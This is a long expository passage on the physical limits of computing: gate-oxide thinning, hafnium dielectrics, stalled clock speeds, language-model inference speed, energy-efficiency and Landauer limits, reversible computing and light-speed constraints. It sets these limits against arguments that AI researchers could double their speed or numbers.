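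Near the surfaces of the oxide layer, Muller's team found empty energy levels 3 electronvolts lower than in the bulk, at about the same height as those of the neighbouring silicon. They attributed these levels to electron waves from the silicon that fade out inside the oxide. Oxygen atoms at the boundary also have fewer oxygen neighbours than those in the middle. *Electronic Properties of the Si/SiO2 Interface from First Principles*, a calculation published in 2000, reproduced the measured spectra and linked the size of the energy gap to the number of oxygen neighbours. The calculated gap was considerably smaller within half a nanometre of the silicon.

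In a layer nominally one nanometre thick, about half of the oxygen signal came from atoms at the boundaries. When the researchers heated the layer to 1,050 °C for ten seconds, as chip makers did in production, its surfaces became rougher and the two boundary regions overlapped. The layer then leaked 10 amperes per square centimetre. In a layer of 1.8 nanometres, the two regions did not overlap, and the leakage was a million times lower.

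Muller's team judged that a satisfactory barrier must be six times as thick as the distance over which the electron waves fade. This gave a minimum of 0.7 nanometres, or four silicon atoms, for a perfectly smooth layer. Roughness added about 0.6 nanometres with the methods of the time. Better manufacturing could reduce the roughness but not the 0.7 nanometres. The team put the practical minimum at 1.2 nanometres, and Timp and colleagues, who worked at the same laboratory, put it at 1.3. The layer the industry expected to need by 2012 was too thin to be practical.

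Schulz (1999) discussed the result in a *Nature* commentary titled *The end of the road for silicon?*. The Bell Labs paper's claim was narrower, since its minimum applied only to silicon dioxide, though the paper noted that nobody had yet identified a practical replacement.

### Earlier limits and what Intel built

Estimates of the minimum insulation thickness had been falling for decades. In *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*, Hoeneisen and Mead (1972) put it at 5 nanometres because of tunnelling. Their example of the smallest practical transistor ran at 2 volts and had a channel 400 nanometres long, a tenth the length of the shortest channels at the time. About 30 million transistors of this size would fit on a square centimetre. Since the number of components per chip was doubling every year, they expected the industry to reach this limit within a decade.

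A later estimate, in the National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics*, assumed an insulator 3 nanometres thick, to avoid tunnelling. The shortest possible channel was then about 100 nanometres, or 50 with a better arrangement of impurities in the silicon.

| Source | Thinnest silicon dioxide | Shortest channel |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeneisen and Mead, 1972 | 5 nm | 400 nm at 2 volts, 150 nm at the lowest voltage |
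| National Academies, 1990s | 3 nm | 50 to 100 nm |
| Bell Labs, 1999 and 2000 | 1.2 to 1.3 nm | not calculated |
| Taur, 2002 | 1.0 to 1.5 nm | 20 nm at room temperature |
| Intel's processors, 2003 to 2007 | 1.2 nm | about 35 nm |

Intel's insulator was about a quarter as thick as the 1972 minimum. Nvidia's B200 now fits 208 billion transistors on roughly 16 square centimetres of silicon, more than 400 times the density that Hoeneisen and Mead thought possible.

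Hoeneisen and Mead were wrong partly because they left generous safety margins. Thick layers of insulator break down at a little over 6 million volts per centimetre, so they capped the electric field at 3 million, a value they called arbitrary. One volt across 1.2 nanometres produces a field of up to 8 million volts per centimetre, but very thin layers turned out to withstand stronger fields than thick ones. Hoeneisen and Mead also set the minimum thickness at the point where tunnelling begins to weaken the insulation. Later engineers instead asked how much leakage a chip could tolerate, which Taur put at about 10 amperes per square centimetre.

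The minimum thickness of the insulation depends on how the chip is used. *Device scaling limits of Si MOSFETs and their application dependencies*, a 2001 paper that compared memory, portable devices and fast processors, concluded that shrinking has many end points instead of one. A phone on standby, for example, can tolerate much less leakage than a server. But even chips that tolerated more leakage could not have insulation much thinner than 1.2 nanometres, because removing each further atom of thickness would have multiplied the leakage by almost thirty.

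### The switch to hafnium

*The High-k Solution*, by Bohr, Chau and two other Intel engineers, reports that electrons began to trickle through the insulator in the chips of 2001. Two years later, Intel's next generation had a layer of 1.2 nanometres and about 100 times the leakage. Intel kept the same thickness in the generation after that, because it could not tolerate a layer even a fraction of an atom thinner. Dennard, whose scaling rule required the thinning, wrote that it had "come to an end unless a high-κ solution succeeds".

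The solution follows from the formula for capacitance. The gate's hold on the channel depends on k/t, so a material with a higher k can be thicker without weakening it. Engineers compare such materials by their equivalent thickness, the thickness of silicon dioxide that would have the same capacitance. Setting 3.9 divided by the equivalent thickness equal to k/t gives

equivalent thickness = t × 3.9/k.

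Hafnium oxide has a k of about 20, so a 3-nanometre layer has an equivalent thickness of 3 × 3.9/20, or about 0.6 nanometres. The gate works as well with this layer as with a layer of silicon dioxide two atoms thick, but an electron has to tunnel five times as far. Hafnium oxide is a weaker barrier per nanometre, because an electron needs only about half as much energy to enter it, but the extra distance more than makes up for this.

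Making it work took over a decade. Intel and other companies began looking for a replacement in the mid-1990s, and researchers at 14 American universities tested hundreds of combinations of materials. For the first two years, everything Intel tried worked poorly because electric charge got trapped in tiny gaps in the new films. Intel solved this by depositing the material one layer of atoms at a time. But the resulting transistors needed too much voltage to turn on, and their electrons moved slowly. The same property that gives hafnium oxide its high k also makes its atoms vibrate in a way that scatters passing electrons. A metal gate contains hundreds of times as many free electrons as the silicon gates of the time, and these shield the channel from the vibrations. Intel therefore had to replace the gate as well, using a different metal for each of the two types of transistor on a chip.

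Intel (2003) announced that the new material reduced leakage more than a hundredfold and might be in processors by 2007, a date the company met. Gate leakage in the finished chips fell more than tenfold, less than announced, probably because Intel used some of the improvement to strengthen the gate's control of the current. Designers could have 25 percent more current with the same leakage between source and drain, or the same current with less than a fifth of that leakage. An Intel engineer quoted in Physics Today said that processed wafers cost only about 3 percent more.

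Faster-thinking researchers could have shortened this search only partly. Simulations helped identify the metal gate as the answer, but researchers spent much of the decade making test devices and finding out what was wrong with them.

Hafnium oxide has a limit too. IEEE's *High-K gate dielectrics* explains that a film much like silicon dioxide, 0.5 to 1 nanometre thick, inevitably forms between the hafnium oxide and the silicon. The film's thickness adds directly to the equivalent thickness, so 0.5 nanometres of it would raise the equivalent thickness in the example above from 0.6 to 1.1 nanometres. Osburn (2006), who directed the universities' research, concluded that going below 0.7 nanometres would require materials with a still higher k and a thinner film underneath. Laboratories have since reached equivalent thicknesses below 0.5 nanometres by drawing oxygen out of the film, but thinning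 the film can slow the electrons in the channel.

### Leakage from source to drain

Even with a better insulator, some electrons always have enough thermal energy to get over the gate's barrier and cross the channel while the switch is off. At room temperature, this current falls by at most a factor of ten for every 0.06 volts by which the gate raises the barrier, regardless of the insulator. The short channel increases the current further by letting the drain lower the barrier.

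In Taur's analysis, the drain's influence is proportional to e^(−πL/2λ), where L is the length of the channel and λ is roughly the depth of silicon under the gate's control plus three times the thickness of the silicon dioxide. Taur recommended a channel at least 1.5 to 2 times as long as λ. Shortening the channel from 2λ to λ makes the drain's influence almost five times as strong.

The formula also shows why changing the insulator had limited benefit. With 12 nanometres of silicon and 1.2 nanometres of silicon dioxide, λ is 15.6 nanometres. An insulator with half that equivalent thickness reduces λ only to 13.8 nanometres, because most of λ comes from the thickness of the silicon. To reduce λ much further, engineers had to make the silicon thinner and bring the gate closer to all of it.

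Intel did this in its 2012 processors by turning the channel into a narrow upright fin, with the gate covering three sides. The newest transistors have a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate wraps all the way around each one. Samsung began producing these in 2022, and Intel and TSMC followed in 2025. Both shapes depend on the method Intel adopted for hafnium oxide, which deposits one layer of atoms at a time and so coats the sides and undersides of a structure evenly.

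The last obstacle is also tunnelling. Even with a wrap-around gate, electrons can tunnel through the switched-off channel from source to drain if the gate is short enough. The DOE Office of Science's *Smallest Transistor Ever* puts the limit for silicon at a gate length of about 5 nanometres. Gate length in commercial chips fell from 35 nanometres in 2007 to about 20 in 2016, and has fallen slowly since then.

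### What a smaller process now delivers

Manufacturers name each generation of their process after a length, but the names stopped describing any part of the transistor long ago. In Intel's 45-nanometre generation of 2007, one feature was only 35 nanometres long. Today the names are too small instead of too large. In the industry's projections for a "3-nanometre" process, neighbouring gates are 48 nanometres apart and the closest wires are 24 nanometres apart. A 2-nanometre process is therefore much further from atomic scale than its name suggests, although the insulator in transistors has been close to that scale for two decades.

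Memory shows the slowdown most clearly. Processors keep the data they are working on in cells of six transistors each. In 2006, a cell on Intel's test chips took up a little more than a third of a square micrometre. By 2020, TSMC had reduced this to 0.021 square micrometres, about a sixteenth of the area, but the cell in its main 3-nanometre process of 2023 was the same size. The six transistors have to match closely, which is harder when they are small because a few extra or missing atoms matter more. Hoeneisen and Mead had already calculated that a transistor needed about 170 impurity atoms in its critical region to keep this random variation acceptable on a chip with a million transistors.

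Memory has started to shrink again, but slowly. TSMC's planned A14 process should hold 48 megabits per square millimetre, 1.28 times as many as its current N2P process, according to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's roadmap. Each bit would take up 22 percent less area, compared with about 50 percent less for a full step under the old rule.

Shrinking transistors no longer makes them much cheaper either. The cost per transistor fell steadily until around 2012, but by many industry estimates it has hardly changed since, because the price of a processed wafer has risen almost as fast as the number of transistors on it. IT之家 reports that wafer prices may rise by as much as 20 percent in 2027. TSMC has said that its A14 process will fit about 20 percent more logic into the same area, so a price rise of that size would cancel the saving. Computing per dollar has kept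 improving, mainly through better chip designs and numbers stored in fewer bits. But Solomonoff's version of the doubling argument relies on computing getting cheaper, and falling transistor costs, once one of the main causes of that, now contribute little.

### The roadmap in late 2026

TSMC presented its latest roadmap at a forum in Munich, as IT之家 reported on 30 November 2026. The company's 2-nanometre family will remain in use for years. Its final version, N2U, is due in 2028 and is about 4 percent faster than N2P at the same power. A16, which should enter mass production around the end of 2026, moves the power supply to the back of the wafer, leaving more room for signal wires on the front. It mainly suits large AI chips that use a lot of power, and Nvidia is reportedly the first customer. A14 is due in 2028, and Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume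 production* that trial production should start in 2027. A13 and A12 should follow in 2029.

The expected gains are small by historical standards. A14 should be up to 14 percent faster than N2P at the same power, or use up to 23 percent less power at the same speed. At 14 percent every two years, speed would double in a little over ten years. TSMC expects A12 to be 2.3 times as energy-efficient as N3P, which went into production about five years before A12 is due. Under Dennard scaling, energy efficiency rose by a factor of 2.8 in a single two-year step.

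Development is also getting slower. TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said in July 2026 that it now takes five to seven years to develop a process like A14, build the factories and reach mass production, according to TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026).

Intel's 18A process already combines wrap-around gates with power delivered from the back of the chip, and the company plans to follow it with 14A before the end of the decade. Imec, a Belgian research centre that works with most of the large chip makers, expects manufacturers to start stacking the two types of transistor on top of each other in the early 2030s, which would save area without making either one smaller. It expects channels made of materials only a few atoms thick from about the mid-2030s.

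The best-known of these materials is molybdenum disulfide. In 2016, researchers in California used it to build a transistor with a gate one nanometre long, a fifth of the supposed minimum for silicon. The gate was a single carbon nanotube. The transistor passed about a million times as much current when on as when off. Electrons have a larger effective mass in molybdenum disulfide than in silicon, which makes them less likely to tunnel through the barrier. A sheet of the material can also be just one molecular layer thick, so the gate controls its full thickness.

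One working transistor is far from a product. Only the gate was one nanometre long, and the whole device was much larger. Manufacturers would have to grow nearly flawless sheets across entire wafers and find ways to connect metal wires to them with little resistance. In 2025, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai built a simple processor from about 5,900 molybdenum disulfide transistors. A B200 has roughly 35 million times as many transistors.

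The limit that Bell Labs measured was real. Intel's silicon dioxide layer never got thinner than 1.2 nanometres, although the industry's plans for 2012 had required less than one. Transistors kept shrinking despite predictions that they would stop, because engineers who could no longer make the insulator thinner could still raise its dielectric constant (k). They were also fortunate that a material existed with a high k, a sufficient energy barrier and the stability to survive next to hot silicon. The remedies for source-to-drain leakage leave less room for another such step, because a gate can do no more than surround the channel, and a channel cannot be thinner than one layer of its material. Hafnium's success is a good reason to doubt predictions of a sudden halt, but it does not make a replacement for silicon more likely to arrive on time.

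## Heat and the end of rising clock speeds

In October 2004, Intel canceled a 4-gigahertz Pentium that it had planned to sell by the end of the year. Its fastest processor at the time ran at 3.6 gigahertz. Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004) reported that future gains would probably come from larger on-chip memory and from putting two slower processors on one chip. Hafnium oxide later eliminated most of the leakage through the gate insulator, but clock speeds did not resume their earlier growth, because most of a processor's heat comes from switching its transistors.

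### Why shrinking once kept chips cool

Each time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges the gates and wires connected to it, which together act as a capacitor. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V draws an energy of CV² from the power supply. Half of this turns into heat during charging and the other half when the capacitor discharges. If the clock ticks f times a second and a circuit goes through this cycle on a fraction α of the ticks, its power, as lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame explain, is

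P = αCV²f.

Dennard's rule follows from this formula. Suppose engineers divide every length, and also the voltage, by the same factor s, which is about 1.4 for one generation:

- The capacitance is proportional to a transistor's area divided by the thickness of its insulator. The area shrinks by s² and the thickness by s, so C falls by s.
- The charge to move is CV, which falls by s², while the current that moves it falls by s. Switching therefore takes 1/s of the time, and f can rise by s.
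- The power per transistor changes by (1/s) × (1/s²) × s = 1/s².

Since s² times as many transistors now fit into each square millimetre, the power per square millimetre stays the same.

Dennard, his IBM colleague Fritz Gaensslen and four others published these rules in 1974, according to *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (The Shape of Code, 2026). Dale Critchlow, who worked with them, recalls in *MOSFET Scaling* that engineers at the time did their calculations on slide rules and knew scaling arguments well. The group noticed that smaller transistors would stay reliable if the electric fields inside them did not change, and Dennard and Gaensslen worked out the theory a few days later.

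Chip makers followed Dennard's scaling rules only loosely. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) shows that the supply voltage stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. Chip makers could keep it there because they were switching to CMOS, a type of circuit that pairs two complementary transistors so that current flows almost only during switching. CMOS used about a tenth of the power of the older type. After the mid-1990s, the voltage fell in step with transistor size. But clock speeds doubled with each generation, rather than rising 1.4-fold as Dennard scaling allows, because designers also fitted less work into each clock tick. Power per unit of area rose 30-fold over the period, so chips were already getting hotter before the voltage stopped falling.

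### The 60-millivolt limit

A transistor turns on when its gate reaches a certain voltage, called the threshold. Dennard scaling requires the threshold to fall along with the supply voltage, and the physics of heat prevents this. Electrons in silicon have a range of thermal energies, and the share with enough energy to cross a barrier of V volts is e^(−qV/kT), where q is the charge of an electron, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. To cut the current tenfold, the barrier has to rise by

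(kT/q) × ln 10 = 0.026 × 2.3 = 0.06 volts, or 60 millivolts, at room temperature.

The formula contains no length and no property of the material, so a smaller transistor or a better insulator does not change it. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) stress that it applies to every field-effect transistor. Sanders had spent years at Stanford researching ways around it.

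In a transistor with a threshold of 0.3 volts, the current with the gate at zero is at best 100,000 times lower than at the threshold. One more Dennard step would lower the threshold to 0.21 volts and reduce that factor to about 3,200, so each switched-off transistor would leak about 32 times as much. Two steps would halve the threshold. Each one would then leak about 300 times as much as at 0.3 volts, and the chip would have four times as many transistors.

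Lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold slows a chip down, because a transistor's current depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. Designers therefore choose both voltages together to get the most speed for a given power. Horowitz and colleagues report that the best compromise has leakage power at about 30 percent of switching power, so part of the leakage in fast chips of the time was deliberate. The supply voltage fell from about 1.3 volts around 2001 to about 0.7 volts today. Dennard scaling would have required that drop within two generations, or about four years.

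According to Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends*, each generation used to allow 2.8 times as many switching events per joule, so a chip with twice as many transistors could run its clock 1.4 times as fast on the same power. Later generations allowed only twice as many events per joule, so doubling the transistors used up the whole gain and left none for a faster clock. If the voltage had stayed completely fixed, only the capacitance would have fallen, and the resulting gain of 1.4 times would have been too small to run twice as many transistors on the same power, even at the same clock speed.

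Cooling helps in principle, because the 60 millivolts fall in proportion to absolute temperature, to about 15 in liquid nitrogen, but the actual gain in speed is small. In January 2025, an enthusiast cooled an Intel processor with liquid helium and reached a record 9.12 gigahertz, less than 1.5 times the speed of the fastest model on sale.

### Clock speeds from 1971 to 2026

| Year | Processor | Top clock speed (megahertz) | Doubling time since the row above |
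|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 0.74 | |
| 1978 | Intel 8086 | 5 | 2.5 years |
| 1989 | Intel 80486 | 25 | 4.7 years |
| 2000 | AMD Athlon | 1,000 | 2.1 years |
| 2004 | Intel Pentium 4 570J | 3,800 | about 2 years |
| about 2013 | Intel Core i7 | 3,900 | over 200 years |
| 2024 | Intel Core i9-14900KS | 6,200 | 16 years |
| 2026 | AMD Venice (for servers) | just over 5,000 | no growth |

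From 1971 to 2004, clock speed doubled about every 2.7 years, and in the 1990s it doubled about every two years. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade At The Ceiling* (2014) cites predictions from 2002 that processors would reach 30 gigahertz by 2010. The Pentium 4 570J gave off up to 115 watts of heat at 3.8 gigahertz. At 30 gigahertz, the same chip would have given off more than 900 watts, even with no increase in voltage. University of North Dakota's *The Power Wall* shows that the clock speed and power of Intel's processors rose together for decades and then levelled off together. Power levelled off at about the most heat that ordinary cooling can remove.

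Design & Reuse's *Are Processors Running Out Of Steam?* notes that by the early 2010s, Intel's i7 ran at 3.5 gigahertz and briefly at 3.9. AMD's desktop chips have topped out at 5.7 gigahertz since 2022. TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz* reported in December 2026 that leakers disagree about whether the next ones will pass 6 gigahertz. Reaching that speed would be a gain of about 5 percent.

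The number of transistors kept rising. *AMD EPYC Venice CPUs Stomp NVIDIA's Vera With 20% Faster Single-Core* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes AMD's Venice, which has 203 billion transistors, about 1,600 times as many as the Pentium 4. Its clock is only about a third faster. Most of the added transistors went into memory and more cores, each of which is a complete processor. Venice has up to 256 cores, compared with one in the Pentium 4.

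Programmers noticed the change quickly. In *The Free Lunch Is Over* (2005), the software engineer Herb Sutter calculated that Intel would already have been selling 10-gigahertz chips if the earlier trend had continued. Until then, programs had run faster on each new processor without any changes. Now programmers had to divide the work among several cores, which Sutter considered the biggest change in software development in many years. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) reports that the speed of a single core rose almost a thousandfold between the late 1980s and 2010 and has stayed "essentially flat" since. That slightly overstates the slowdown, because designers still find ways to do more work per clock cycle, but growth has been much slower since 2010.

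### More researchers, only partly faster

Chip makers chose more cores because this gets more work out of each watt. Within limits, the clock speed a chip can reach is proportional to its voltage, so power grows with the cube of speed. Lowering a core's speed and voltage by 20 percent cuts its power to 51 percent (0.8³) of what it was. Two such cores use about the same power as one at full speed and do 1.6 times the work, if the work can be divided between them. Horowitz and colleagues calculated that a little extra speed in a simple circuit takes about 60 times as much energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts.

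AI chips are an extreme case of this choice. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare three generations of Nvidia chips, from the V100 of 2017 to the H100 of 2022. The computing speed of a complete system rose 16-fold, or about eightfold without the later chips' zero-skipping feature. Clock speed fell from 1.58 gigahertz to 1.41, then rose to 1.98, a net gain of 25 percent.

The end of rising clock speeds weakens Yudkowsky's version of the doubling argument much more than Solomonoff's, because Yudkowsky's depends on faster researchers and Solomonoff's only on more of them. Running more operations in parallel speeds up a single AI researcher only to the extent that many processors can share its work.

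### Which parts of a language model are serial

A language model writes one token at a time because each token depends on all the earlier ones. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about three quarters of an English word. The steps for producing a single token must also happen in order. The numbers that represent the text pass through a stack of layers, around a hundred in some large models, and each layer depends on the output of the previous one.

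Within a layer, nearly all the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which thousands of arithmetic units can do together. Reading is mostly parallel too, because the tokens of a long document are already known and a model can process them all at once, layer by layer. Developers have also found ways to make writing partly parallel. A small, fast model can predict the next few tokens, and the large model then checks them all in one pass.

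How fast a language model writes usually depends on how fast the chip can read its memory. For every token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights per token, at one byte each. Nvidia's B200 reads about 8 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so one chip could write at most 80 tokens per second for a single user, however fast it does arithmetic. Eight chips, each holding an eighth of the weights, could approach 640 tokens per second, though exchanging results takes some time. Parallel hardware can therefore speed up a single AI, up to a point. But operators normally use each fetch to serve dozens of users at once, which raises total output without making any one answer faster.

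### How fast current models write

Specialised chips avoid most of the fetching by keeping the weights in memory on the same silicon as the arithmetic units. Cerebras makes its chips the size of a whole wafer to do this. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, reports that these chips run GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second. Er puts this at 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5 times that of Opus 4.8 in its fast mode, which implies about 68 and 150 tokens per second for those models. Smaller models run faster. Hart (2026), in *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4*, gives speeds for a 70-billion-weight model on Cerebras's newest system and a 31-billion-weight model on chips from its competitor Groq. Most of these figures come from the companies that sell the hardware, and several are maximums.

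People read silently at about 240 words a minute, or 5.3 tokens per second:

| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Multiple of human reading speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 68 | 13 |
| Opus 4.8, fast mode | 150 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras | up to 750 | 140 |
| Llama 3.3 70B on Cerebras | 2,100 to 2,500 | 390 to 470 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq | up to 3,431 | 640 |

A model running at 750 tokens per second writes about two million words in an hour, which a person would need more than two weeks of eight-hour days to read. Comparing this with human thinking is much harder, partly because a lot of human thought is wordless. A model may also write thousands of tokens to reach a conclusion that an expert sees at once, while on other problems it finishes in minutes what takes an expert a day. The multiples in the table show how fast models produce text, and nobody has a reliable way to convert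 that into subjective time.

Even so, AI researchers would probably start well above human speed, whereas in Yudkowsky's series they start at human speed. That would shorten the early doublings, but it would not keep the later ones on schedule. The jump from 68 to 750 tokens per second came more from storing the weights on the chip than from faster transistors, and designers can make that change only once.

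The largest models also show how much easier it is to run many AIs at once than to run one very fast. SnipVote's *Cerebras Deploys Trillion-Parameter AI Models* (2026) summarises how Cerebras spreads a model with 3 trillion weights over 59 wafers and reaches 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second. Each wafer handles its own part of the model and passes the result to the next. Generating a single answer would leave most of the wafers idle at any moment, so Cerebras processes other requests at the same time.

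Stalled clock speeds do not yet limit these systems. At 750 tokens per second, each token takes 1.3 milliseconds, or about 2.7 million ticks of a 2-gigahertz clock. The arithmetic that must happen in sequence takes far fewer ticks. With enough adders, summing 10,000 numbers takes only 14 rounds, since each round halves how many are left. A model with 100 layers, six such sums per layer and four ticks per addition would need about 34,000 ticks. By this rough count, the same clock would allow generating tokens up to 80 times as fast, or about six doublings, if moving data took no time. Signals do take time to travel, so the real room for improvement is smaller.

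### How much energy present technology can still save

Heat limits throughput as well as clock speed. If a chip can give off only so many watts, it can do more operations per second only by using less energy per operation. The number of operations per joule doubled about every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, and since then it has doubled about every 2.7 years.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much further this can go without abandoning present technology. They considered 4-bit operations, which need the least energy, and added up the cost of switching the transistors and of charging the wires between them:

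E = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × V²).

They gave a range for each quantity. Switching a transistor reliably takes at least 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in each operation, so the minimum is about 30 switches per operation. Control circuits could raise this to 3,000. They assumed one wire per switch, 12.5 to 190 nanometres long, and a supply of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. In the middle of these ranges, transistors and wires use about the same amount of energy. Leakage was negligible, because the fin-shaped transistors of the 2010s leak far less than flat ones.

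Ho and colleagues then drew values at random from the ranges many times, and the typical result was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. The energy for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12, so efficiency could still improve by a factor of about 200, or 7.6 doublings. At one doubling every 2.7 years, it would reach that level in about 2043. The range within one standard deviation runs from a factor of about 40 to about 1,000, or roughly five to ten doublings.

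The B200 already performs about 2.25 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, which leaves room for about a 130-fold improvement, or seven doublings.

The estimate is probably optimistic for AI, since it mostly leaves out the long wires that connect a chip to its memory. Ho and colleagues list typical figures of about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 16-bit operation and about 80 picojoules for fetching a 16-bit number from ordinary memory. A language model that writes for one user at a time does very little arithmetic with each number it fetches, so better arithmetic circuits alone would save little energy.

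Katti and colleagues cite a much higher minimum of about 0.1 picojoules per operation. Their table puts the H100 at 5.65 trillion operations per joule, or 0.18 picojoules each, so less than one doubling of efficiency would remain. They attribute the limit partly to Ho and colleagues, whose estimate works out at 0.0034 picojoules even for 16-bit operations. The 0.1 picojoule figure seems to describe what engineers can expect from familiar designs more than what physics allows.

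Even the full 200-fold gain would be in throughput, not serial speed. The most efficient chips run at very low voltages, where transistors switch slowly. A designer who wants faster steps has to give up some of the energy savings.

Energy costs also limit how cheap computing can get, which matters for Solomonoff's version of the argument. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If chips became free and electricity did not get cheaper, computing per dollar could improve 11-fold from the cheaper hardware and about 200-fold from better energy efficiency. The combined improvement would be roughly 2,300-fold, or 11 doublings, while Solomonoff's middle case requires 13 before the research community has grown a hundredfold.

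### Landauer's limit

A different technology could use less energy per operation, but as long as it erases information, it has to release some heat. In 1961, Rolf Landauer of IBM worked out the minimum. Imagine a box that contains a single gas particle, which stands for 1 if it is in the right half and 0 if it is in the left. To erase the bit, one has to make sure that the particle ends up on the left wherever it started, for example by slowly pushing in a piston from the right until the volume has halved. The pressure of one particle in a volume v is kT/v, so the work is

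∫ (kT/v) dv, from half the volume to the full volume, = kT ln 2.

Since the temperature stays constant, the particle gains no energy, and all of this work leaves the box as heat. The same minimum holds for any physical memory, because erasing a bit turns two possible states into one. That lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. At room temperature, the limit is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit.

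Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, convert this into operations. One joule pays for about 3 × 10^20 erasures. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses 8 bits, and they round this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. They put current chips at about 10^13, which leaves 6.5 orders of magnitude:

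| Limit | FLOP per joule | Improvement left | Doublings | Years at 2.7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present chip technology | 2.9 × 10^14 (16-bit) | about 200 times | 7.6 | 21 |
| Landauer's limit | 3 × 10^19 (8-bit) | about 3 million times | 21.6 | 58 |

Davidson and colleagues call their paper a rough research note. The upper part of this range is hard to reach because heat can flip bits at random. The chance that heat pushes a bit over a barrier of energy E is about e^(−E/kT), so a bit held by only kT ln 2 flips half the time. A chip with 200 billion transistors, a tenth of them switching a billion times a second, goes through about 6 × 10^26 switching events a year. For no more than one expected error in that time, E has to be about 62 kT, or 90 times Landauer's limit. If the chip turns all of that energy into heat, as present chips do, the need for reliability removes six or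 seven of the 21.6 doublings.

No technology is close to replacing silicon transistors at this scale. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted in 2023 that the leading laboratory candidates aimed to be about twice as efficient, not thousands of times more efficient. AI systems have become much better at research since then, but any new device would still have to go through the slow physical steps of chip development.

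### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. Logical "and" loses information because an output of 0 could come from three different input pairs. A reversible operation keeps enough information to recover its inputs. The standard example, the Toffoli gate, has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the "and" of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original inputs.

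In 1973, Charles Bennett of IBM showed that a computer can do any calculation without erasing anything. It saves all its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs the calculation backwards to return its memory to the original state. This takes about twice as many steps and much more memory.

The circuits also have to stop wasting the energy they store. An ordinary circuit connects its capacitors directly to the power supply and loses CV²/2 every time it charges one. If the supply voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, the loss is only about CV² × RC/t, where R is the resistance of the path. If t is 20 times RC, the loss is a tenth of the usual amount, and the circuit can return most of the stored energy to the supply when it discharges. Ho and colleagues left such designs out of their estimate because engineers would have to redesign the hardware substantially, partly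 to keep the signals synchronized.

Demonstrations are still at an early stage. In the late 1990s, researchers at MIT built Pendulum, a fully reversible processor made of standard CMOS transistors. In 2012, physicists in Lyon erased a bit stored in the position of a microscopic glass bead, and found that the heat released approached Landauer's limit as they slowed the erasure. In 2025, the start-up Vaire Computing tested a chip that recovers part of its switching energy. None of these is nearly as efficient as an ordinary AI chip at useful work.

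Reversible chips would also save energy by running slowly. Cutting the energy lost per step to a tenth makes each step take about ten times as long, so the chip needs ten times as many circuits to maintain throughput. An AI researcher running on such a chip would use much less energy per thought, but it would think more slowly unless more of its work could run in parallel.

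## The speed-of-light limit

The speed of light, the other limit that Hawking named, would restrict computers even if they gave off no heat. Nothing carries information faster than light, which travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). A processor running at 3 gigahertz finishes a cycle in a third of a nanosecond, in which light travels 10 centimetres. If one part must send a request to another and get an answer within the same cycle, the two can be at most 5 centimetres apart. Electrical signals on a chip's best wires travel at about half the speed of light, which reduces the distance to 2.5 centimetres, less than the width of a large AI chip, which is nearly 3 centimetres on each side.

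### A computer that shrinks to nothing

Suppose every part of a machine must be able to get an answer from every other part within one step. If the machine takes f steps per second and its signals travel at speed v, its greatest possible width is

D = v/(2f).

Whenever the clock frequency f doubles, the distance D that a signal can travel in one cycle halves. A machine half as long, wide and tall has an eighth of the volume, so engineers would have to pack its parts eight times as densely, or four times on a flat chip. One doubling of transistor density under Moore's law shortens the distances on a flat chip by a factor of only 1.4. The smaller machine would also be harder to cool, because if each step takes as much energy as before, it gives off twice as much heat per second through a quarter of the surface.

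In *A computer to think about* (1985), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra imagined a computer that takes one second for the first round of an endless loop and doubles its speed with every round. The rounds take 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 seconds, which is Yudkowsky's series with a first term of one second instead of two years. According to Dijkstra, a mathematician would object that nobody can say what state the machine is in after two seconds. A physicist would reply that the machine has to halve in size at each round because of the speed of light, so it has disappeared by then. Dijkstra thought this was fair, since a computer stuck in an endless loop is lost anyway.

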